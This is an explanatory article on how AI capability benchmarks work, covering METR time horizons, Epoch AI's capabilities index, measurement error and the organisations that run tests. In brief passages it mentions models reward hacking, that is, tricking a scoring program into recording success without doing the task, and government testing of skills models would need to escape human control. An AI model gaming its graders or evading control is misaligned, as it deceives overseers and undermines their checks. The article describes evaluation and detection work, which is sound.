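# Tracking AI progress with benchmarks: how it works and what it can tell forecasters

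## What a capability benchmark measures and who keeps the long-run records

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare AI models. The tasks can be graduate-level chemistry questions, bugs in real software, competition mathematics problems or hacking exercises. Several organisations test each new generation of models on these benchmarks and publish how fast the scores rise. Forecasters and governments use these records to judge what future systems will be able to do. Most of the attention goes to frontier models, those among the most capable when released.

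A benchmark score, usually given as a percentage, depends on both the model and how the tester ran the test. Differences in testing method can change the score enough to matter to anyone drawing a trend line.

### From training to a test result

Nearly all the models in these records are large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build them in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to improve its predictions. Post-training then teaches the model to solve tasks and follow instructions, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts to make them more likely. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in both stages, measured in FLOP (floating-point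 operations).

A tester also chooses how much computation a model can use to answer. This inference budget is often counted in tokens, and a larger one lets the model reason for longer or make more attempts. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and lets it work through many steps as an agent. Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into the prompts, scaffold and budget to get the model's best performance.

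The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a UK government summary of two years of testing, shows how much a model's scaffold (the software around it) affects its performance. The institute used SWE-bench, a public test in which models fix reported problems in open-source software. It compared the strongest model of each period in a basic scaffold with the same model in the best externally built scaffold. In late 2024, the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. For most of the period, a new model in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best combination of model and scaffold. Someone who plotted SWE-bench scores without noting the scaffold could therefore have mistaken a better scaffold for a generation of progress in models. The gap has since narrowed, though the institute could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less or scores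 were nearing the benchmark's maximum.

### What produces a score

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes the dependence as an equation. Without its subscripts it reads:

Y = h(θ; protocol, budget, grader) + error

Y is the score the tester observes for one model on one version of one benchmark at one date. θ (theta) stands for the model's underlying capability, which nobody observes directly and which may be several abilities rather than one. In the full equation, θ has a date attached because developers keep changing models after release. For example, the AI Security Institute plots models by their first release date but tested later versions of some older ones, which makes those older models look better than they were at launch and the pace of improvement look slower.

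Each version of a benchmark has its own function h, which turns capability into a score. MMLU, a long-used set of multiple-choice exam questions, has a successor called MMLU-Pro, which has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning. The same model gets different percentages on the two, so a chart that combined the two sets of scores into one series would show a false drop in capability.

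The protocol covers the prompts and the scaffold, and the budget is the inference budget. The grader may be a program that checks an answer, a human expert, or another language model. Language models increasingly grade open-ended work. The AI Security Institute, for example, has two of them mark laboratory instructions from 1 to 10, where a mark below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. The institute then had some of the instructions carried out in a real laboratory to check the marks. This check is worthwhile because, as Costa notes, researchers have found that the same answers can get different scores when a different model grades them.

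The rest is error, the part due to chance. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the institute normally runs every task ten times. A task solved in three of the ten runs has a success rate of 0.3. The model's score is the average of these rates, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.04. The usual 95% interval then extends about eight percentage points either side of the score, so a three-point lead on such a test is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

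Error bars of this kind don't cover the other terms. If a tester uses a poor scaffold or a small budget, every repetition will score too low, and running more of them won't reveal the problem. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may be underestimating models' peak capabilities because it often lacks access to the interfaces for further training, doesn't push inference budgets to the maximum, and doesn't always build a scaffold to suit the task.

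Costa calls the equation an accounting identity and does not estimate it from data. It is still useful because it lists what else could have changed when Y goes up. A rising score can be read as rising capability only if the version, protocol, budget and grader are held fixed, or if the effect of changing them is measured. Testers can do this, and Costa gives the example of a recent evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, which fixed the scaffold, set a budget in weighted tokens and reported the cost alongside the scores.

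### Early attempts at a record

People were collecting results like these well before language models could do much. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected data on programs for logic puzzles, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, industrial optimisation, and several kinds of machine learning. Grace studied past algorithms to learn what might happen once AI systems could improve their own. Chess programs had gained around fifty Elo points a year for four decades, where the difference between two Elo ratings gives the expected result of a match. Go programs had gained about one stone, the unit of handicap, each year. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year. Gains from better algorithms were between 50% and 100% as large as gains from better hardware, and progress was fairly smooth on the scale of years.

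Grace's warnings have held up at least as well as her numbers. Whether progress is speeding up depends on the unit. Each time programmers double a chess program's speed, the number of positions it examines doubles, while its Elo rating rises by about the same amount. People who write about progress are drawn to fields where it is striking, so published trends lean towards the fast ones. Grace therefore trusted competitions planned in advance more than histories assembled afterwards. She also expected easily measured qualities to improve faster than vague ones, especially once developers use the measure to guide their work. For example, a speech recognition system's performance in a quiet room is easier to score than the range of places where it works, even though users care about that range.

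Four years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, tried to build a single public record for the whole field. Its launch announcement said EFF wanted to know the "ratio of hype to real progress" and which kinds of AI would soon need legal and political attention. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) listed problems such as image recognition, one or more metrics for each problem, and the dated scores of particular programs on each metric. It included data from Grace and many others. Eckersley and Nasser also proposed a metric for whether a single system could solve every other solved problem on the page, and marked it unsolved. In 2017 the scores on each metric came from a different line of specialised programs, but today the same general model is tested in mathematics, biology and programming, so it now makes sense to ask how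 scores in different fields move together.

The Open Philanthropy Project supported the EFF work, but nobody has updated the page since 2017, its first year, so it is not much use for tracking trends.

The Stanford AI Index began the same year and is still running. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* tracked technical performance as well as activity such as conference attendance and venture investment, and discussed how hard it is to compare machines with people. EFF supplied some of its data. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, the index grew out of AI100, a hundred-year study of AI, which funded it along with Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao.

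### Who keeps the records in 2026

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth edition of the index, covers research, the economy, medicine, education and public opinion as well as capability, and mostly compiles results that others have produced. The index is a Stanford HAI initiative with outside supporting partners, and its steering committee includes people from Anthropic, Google and Salesforce. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) puts different tests on one chart by expressing each year's best score as a percentage of a human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than the human reference group. A model could beat a human baseline and still get most of the answers wrong. On the AI Security Institute's own biology questions, for example, the human experts, mostly PhD holders, scored 38%.

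Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, estimates the training compute of published models, runs a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath, and combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Funders* page lists about $48 million since June 2022 from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and nearly half of that arrived in October 2026. Epoch AI also does contract work for companies whose models it measures, including developing FrontierMath for OpenAI and running evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. It holds some AI and semiconductor stocks as well. Epoch AI discloses these ties, which are relevant to anyone using its scores, and says it looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners.

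METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), another nonprofit, keeps the record that forecasters probably quote most. It tracks models' time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. METR has stricter funding rules than Epoch AI. It accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. Donors provide nearly all of its funding, and in August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months.

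Two governments do their own testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests models' skills in cyber security, chemistry and biology, their ability to work autonomously, and the skills they would need to escape human control. It also tests how well developers' safeguards hold. DSIT (2025) put the institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2030. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The institute can test some models before release, which few outsiders can. But its published trends are hard to check because it does not name models or companies in them and keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret to prevent misuse.

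CAISI, the US counterpart, is also publicly funded, but its status is less settled. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had backed a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. In October, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark it produced with the centre to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI [sic] partnership*, 2026).

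Keeping a continuous record of AI progress costs money partly because the tests need replacing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. The best models then score too near the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. The researchers want governments and foundations to pay for continuous testing outside the companies that build the models.

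These five programmes offer fewer than five independent views of AI progress. The AI Index takes data from Epoch AI, Epoch AI has worked on a software benchmark for METR, and the AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors and borrows its method for measuring task length. Costa assembled a public record of 62 AI systems up to August 2026, and 52 of its 71 quantitative results came from METR. By a standard index of concentration, that is equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. Costa chose the systems partly with METR's measurements in mind, so METR's share would be lower in a broader collection. Even so, any flaw in a set of tasks can affect all the results based on it.

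### Going beyond a result

A score reported with its protocol and budget describes the result of a past test. Forecasters want to use it to predict results on other tasks, for larger training runs or at later dates, and evidence that supports one of these predictions may not support the others.

Applying a benchmark result to other tasks assumes that a model good at the benchmark is also good at those tasks. Supporting that assumption requires results from the same models on both. A model can do well on one task and poorly on another that looks similar. The AI Security Institute found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to design the whole plasmid, for instance because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

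To predict how a larger training run will score, forecasters need to know how performance varies with training compute, so they need models for which both figures exist. In Costa's record, only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute figures were missing for every closed model from 2026 in the sample, and METR had measured none of the 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The gaps depend on what companies choose to disclose, so a statistician cannot treat them as random.

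To extend a trend to later dates, the forecaster has to state exactly what is being predicted, what score would count as reaching it, and whether the trend is measured against calendar time or compute. The forecaster also needs a reason to think that whatever drove the trend will keep driving it at the same rate. The AI Security Institute wrote that its Trends Report "should not be read as a forecast", and that caution proved justified. The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In 2026 the institute described a doubling every few months, said the doubling had sped up, and reported that recent models were above its earlier trends.

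Many public predictions combine more than one of these inferences. For example, someone who concludes from a coding benchmark that AI will do most software engineers' jobs by 2028 is inferring job performance from benchmark scores, and future performance from present performance. A long, smooth run of past scores is some evidence for the inference about the future, but almost none for the inference about job performance.

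## Measuring progress by how long a task takes people

Unlike a percentage score, METR's time horizons show how hard the tasks were, measured by how long they take people. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026.

### Timing the people and testing the models

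METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results, describes the procedure. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and come from two larger collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of shorter software tasks. The version of the suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

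METR counts work as a single task only if it can't easily be split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could work on them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes another fault.

To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours (not two and a half), which suits a scale on which every doubling counts the same. For 29% of the tasks, METR used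 an expert's estimate because it had no usable times, for instance because too few people succeeded.

METR then prepares the model by using a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. For the real test, it runs the model six independent times on each task in a larger set, up to a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards METR looks for reward hacking, where a model gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the task as intended. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the score. METR also checks that the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

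Six runs on one task give much less information than one run on each of six tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated runs were independent, a model would pass every run or fail every run of a task in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%. The precision of a horizon estimate therefore depends mainly on the number of tasks. Even that number overstates the independent evidence, because the 228 tasks belong to only 79 families of related tasks. METR allows for this by giving each task in a large family less weight. To get confidence intervals, it repeatedly resamples families, tasks and runs and re-estimates the horizon each time.

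### From results to a horizon

The next step is to fit a curve that relates a model's success to the length of the task. METR uses a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the model's probability of completing it. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success (using the natural logarithm), which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles, and α sets the overall level. METR estimates both numbers separately for each model. Solving for the task length at which the model succeeds with probability q gives the horizon:

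log₂(t_q) = (α − log(q / (1 − q))) / β

For q = 0.5 the log-odds term disappears, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

For example, METR first estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes). Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), which took the figure from METR's report on the model. These two numbers determine the whole curve.

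The model's predicted success rate falls from 80% on 25-minute tasks to 50% on 137-minute tasks, an increase in task length of log₂(137/25) = 2.45 doublings. Over that range, the log-odds of success fall from log(0.8/0.2), or 1.386, to zero, so the slope β is 1.386/2.45, or about 0.56 per doubling. An 8-hour task is another 1.81 doublings longer, which puts the log-odds at about −1.02. The curve therefore predicts that the model will complete about 26% of tasks that take a person a full working day.

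The same slope implies that GPT-5 fails at some short tasks. The curve puts its 90% horizon at about nine minutes and its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could change the result.

The theory of language models doesn't require the curve to be logistic. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of models on a public collection of mathematical programming problems, treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary of the data and also tries a curve on which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. But curves that agree at the 50% point can give different success rates on much shorter or longer tasks. An exponential decay through GPT-5's 50% horizon would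 give about 9% success on an 8-hour task, compared with 26% for the logistic curve. The 50% horizon is therefore safer to quote than a success rate from the far end of the curve.

### What a two-hour horizon means

MIT Technology Review thinks people have often misread METR's chart because its measures are complicated, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One source of confusion is that the chart's hours are hours of human work. When models complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write the code in one go and look fewer things up. So a 2-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours, or that someone can safely leave it alone for that long.

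The contractors METR times are skilled but know nothing about the project beforehand, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code could finish sooner, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need for equivalent work in their own job. It warns against reading an 8-hour horizon as a day of an experienced employee's work.

A 50% success rate on 2-hour tasks could mean that the model has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the rest. GPT-5's results were in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Trying again can help with the mixed third, but probably won't help with the tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

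Finally, a horizon applies only to the kind of task METR tests. These tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### The trend over release dates

To estimate the pace of progress, METR plots the horizons of frontier models against their release dates. It puts the horizons on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line:

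log₂(horizon) = a + (release date) / D

D is the doubling time. In March 2025, METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months across models released since 2019, which is roughly 3.3-fold growth a year.

METR revised the suite in January 2026. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR dropped 15 tasks and added 73, raising the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR then tested 14 of the original 33 models on the new suite. The table gives the doubling times for both versions, with confidence intervals where METR published them.

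| Models released | Version 1.0 (170 tasks) | Version 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, reusing the old estimates for models before 2023 |
| since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Two choices affect the answer. One is the starting date. Within version 1.1, the doubling time since 2024 is less than half the doubling time since 2019, which means growth of about 17-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had already described a similar speed-up in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, putting the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. A short window picks up a change of pace sooner, but it contains few models, so one unusual release can change the estimate a lot.

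The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For models released since 2023, the new suite shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models, by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and raised them for recent ones, by 55% for GPT-5 (from 138 to 214 minutes). METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The confidence intervals for the two trends overlap, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if the suites shared no tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical study of METR's public data, counts 155 tasks that appear in both versions and concludes that the two versions are not independent replications.

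METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as some that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

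A doubling time of 3.6 months isn't clear evidence of a speed-up during 2026. It is about 110 days, which is between the two figures METR gave in January 2026 for models since 2023 and since 2024. Some press coverage makes the comparison harder by saying that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original estimate, from March 2025, was seven months, and four months is close to the January 2026 figure for models released since 2023.

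The horizons are much less certain than the smooth line on the chart makes them look. The next table gives METR's estimates for selected models. All but the last two come from Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
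| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | not given in press reports |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the twelve hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks, the human times for those are more often guesses, and the best models already succeeded at nearly everything in it. METR has warned since May 2026 that this suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans about 3.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is well over a year of progress, so the January suite was little help in telling which of two strong models was ahead.

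### How well human time works as a unit

METR's curve treats the human time for each task as exact, though it is an average of a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November, carried that uncertainty through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Random error in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, which makes sense because a task that defeated some of the experts is harder than the successful times alone suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

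Forecasters can put more trust in the trend ("doubling every four months") than in the horizons themselves ("five hours"), because some errors in the task lengths change the horizons but not the trend. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as the experts it had in mind, every task length would be twice what it should be, and so would every model's horizon. On a logarithmic scale, this moves all the points up by the same amount and doesn't change the slope of the line.

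This protection fails if the error changes with task length. For example, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should relative to the short ones, and the chart would understate how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. Estimated times could cause a similar problem if experts tend to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate long tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite.

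Even perfectly measured times might not track what models find difficult. METR's equation assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, checked this with METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, which can bend but never slope downwards:

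log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each model has its own α, but all share β and f. In the more elaborate version, every task also has its own difficulty, and f gives only the average difficulty for tasks of a given length. This approach comes from item-response theory, in which test designers use one set of answers to estimate both how hard the questions are and how able the pupils are.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, as METR assumes, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The statisticians found that a model with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely than one with a 4-minute horizon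 to complete a task of any given length.

There is good reason to believe the bend is real. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the results on the families left out. Their curves beat the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these models the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

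Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they found that human time strongly predicts whether models succeed across the suite. (METR's own attempt to use it for video understanding went much less well.) They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and rescaled the results to fit METR's chart. The resulting points matched METR's almost exactly, and more closely than their improved horizons did. METR's chart therefore looks like a good record of how models compare in ability on these tasks. Converting that ability into minutes and hours is less exact, especially for models in the 2-to-30-minute range.

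Newer models are past that range, but the curve could bend again at longer task lengths. The January suite stops at tasks of about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line beyond that. The November suite includes longer tasks, but according to Faisal most of its human times are estimates. There is therefore much less evidence for the work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra than for the one-hour figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

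## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

METR can compare models directly because it runs them on the same tasks. Published benchmark scores rarely allow this, because different models have often taken different tests. Testers ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, mostly on models from 2023 and 2024, and the far harder FrontierMath mostly on later ones. Running the missing tests wouldn't help much, because a 2023 model would get almost nothing right on FrontierMath and a 2025 model would get almost everything right on GSM8K.

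Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by working out how much harder one test is than another from the results of models that took more than one. Three of the paper's five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the research. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a running score for each model. The index includes Google's own models, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as an independent product to which Epoch AI has full rights.

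### The equation and what it estimates

The method rests on one equation:

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve, also used by METR, that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. Each AI model has a single capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas here the difficulty has to be estimated from the models' scores.

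The slope describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep slope therefore helps a benchmark separate models close to its difficulty, but it also means that scores soon approach the maximum as models improve.

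How precisely a score measures a model's capability also depends on where the score falls on the curve. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a simple calculation in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath puts a model's ECI at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. A complete table of models and benchmarks would have had 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of it was empty. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

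The researchers gave the software no release dates or training compute when it estimated the models' capabilities. When they plotted the estimates for frontier models against release dates, the points rose in roughly a straight line. The equation doesn't force this pattern, so the steady rise is a finding about the scores, at least as measured on this scale.

### Comparing two models that share no test

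Suppose model X has a score only on an older benchmark, A, model Y has a score only on a newer one, B, and model Z has scores on both. The figures in this example are invented.

| Model | Test A (slope 0.1) | Test B (slope 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Z | 90% | 20% |
| Y | not tested | 80% |

Rearranging the equation gives the distance between a model and a test:

capability − difficulty = log(score / (1 − score)) / slope

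X scores 50% on test A, so its capability equals A's difficulty. Z scores 90% on A, which puts it log(9)/0.1, or 22 points, above A's difficulty and therefore above X. On test B, Z's score of 20% puts it 7 points below B's difficulty, and Y's score of 80% puts it 7 points above. Y is therefore 14 points ahead of Z and 36 points ahead of X.

The same numbers imply that test B is about 29 points harder than test A. They also predict the two missing scores, about 0.3% for X on B and about 97% for Y on A. Running those tests would have shown that Y was better, but only roughly by how much.

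The comparison depends heavily on Z. If Z's developer had trained it on questions like those in test A, and it would otherwise have scored 80%, Y's true lead over X would be 28 points instead of 36. The example also assumes the slopes are known, because four scores aren't enough to estimate them as well. In the real index, many models have taken each benchmark, so the software can estimate the slopes and the results depend less on any one model.

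Even so, some of the direct links are weak. In early data published by Epoch AI, only five models had scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, so they were near the top of one curve and the bottom of the other. At the bottom of the curve, scores of 1% and 7% are as far apart in capability as scores of 50% and 88%. The index needs benchmarks of intermediate difficulty to connect the two tests reliably.

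### The units and the pace

Benchmark scores can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

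Epoch AI shifts and stretches the ECI results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Ratios between scores are therefore meaningless. GPT-5's score is about 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but this doesn't mean it is 15% more capable, and an ECI of zero would not mean that a model has no abilities.

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability had risen by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In their results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points, and the yearly rise was about 13 ECI points.

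To make these units easier to interpret, the researchers compared them with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models that had both measures, then tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data. According to Epoch AI, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the METR horizon when the index launched. At 13 points a year, horizons would double about every four and a half months.

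METR's January 2026 estimates provide a check on this exchange rate. Epoch AI's early data put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 139, 11 points below GPT-5, which implies a gap of 2.2 doublings. METR's horizons for the two models are 1.8 doublings apart. The original GPT-4 was at 126, which implies 4.9 doublings between it and GPT-5, while METR's figures give 5.9. These results are good for such a rough rule, but an error of one doubling still makes a horizon half or twice its correct length.

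The rule is riskier to use for newer models. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. The rule would convert that score, 24 points above GPT-5's, to a time horizon of about 100 hours. But Epoch AI worked out the rule when no model scored anywhere near that high, and METR relies mostly on estimated human completion times for tasks that long.

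### More data and a new fitting method

The ECI has added models much faster than benchmarks. An early version used 1,123 scores from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. By June 2026 it had 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's page *Baichuan2-13B* now ranks that old Chinese model 228th of 248 models.

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the equation. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. He had written about the index as an independent statistician before Epoch AI hired him to manage it, as he explained in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*.

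The Bayesian method uses the same equation as the old one. Under the old method, the software found a single best value for each capability, difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues drew their error bars by moving one model's capability until the overall fit got 5% worse, so the bars don't show how likely the true value is to lie inside them. The Bayesian method produces thousands of plausible sets of values. A model's ECI is now its average across these sets, and the published interval contains the middle 90% of them. Since each set covers all the models, Epoch AI can also count how often one model ranks above another.

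The new method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes that scores vary less near 0% and 100%. If a benchmark's typical error is 10 percentage points for a model expected to score 50%, it is about 4 points for a model expected to score 95%. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustments such as correcting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. This prevents a model from entering the index based only on tests that were far too easy or too hard for it.

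Epoch AI fixes the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so they have no error bars even though it doesn't know their capabilities exactly. Any uncertainty about the distance between them shows up in the other models' intervals.

The new calculation can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. Because the curve flattens near 100%, it can matter whether a perfect score is replaced with 99% or 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, those two scores correspond to capabilities 11 ECI points apart. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but strong models are the most susceptible because they have the most perfect scores.

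### Whether the intervals are equal

Epoch AI treats the ECI as a linear scale. According to its *FAQ*, a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the data can't establish this. Benchmark scores show fairly well which of two models is better, but the size of the gap depends on the curve the statistician chose.

For example, on the logistic curve, a rise from 90% to 99% on a test is a bigger gain in capability than a rise from 50% to 90%. On the cumulative normal curve, another S-shaped curve that test designers use, it is a smaller gain. Lewis notes that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well as the logistic one.

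Changing the curve for every benchmark at once probably wouldn't change the long-run trend much. Lewis found that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so most of the chart's shape comes from the ordering. His more serious objection is that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. If that assumption is wrong, an apparent change in the pace of AI progress could come from a change in the benchmarks.

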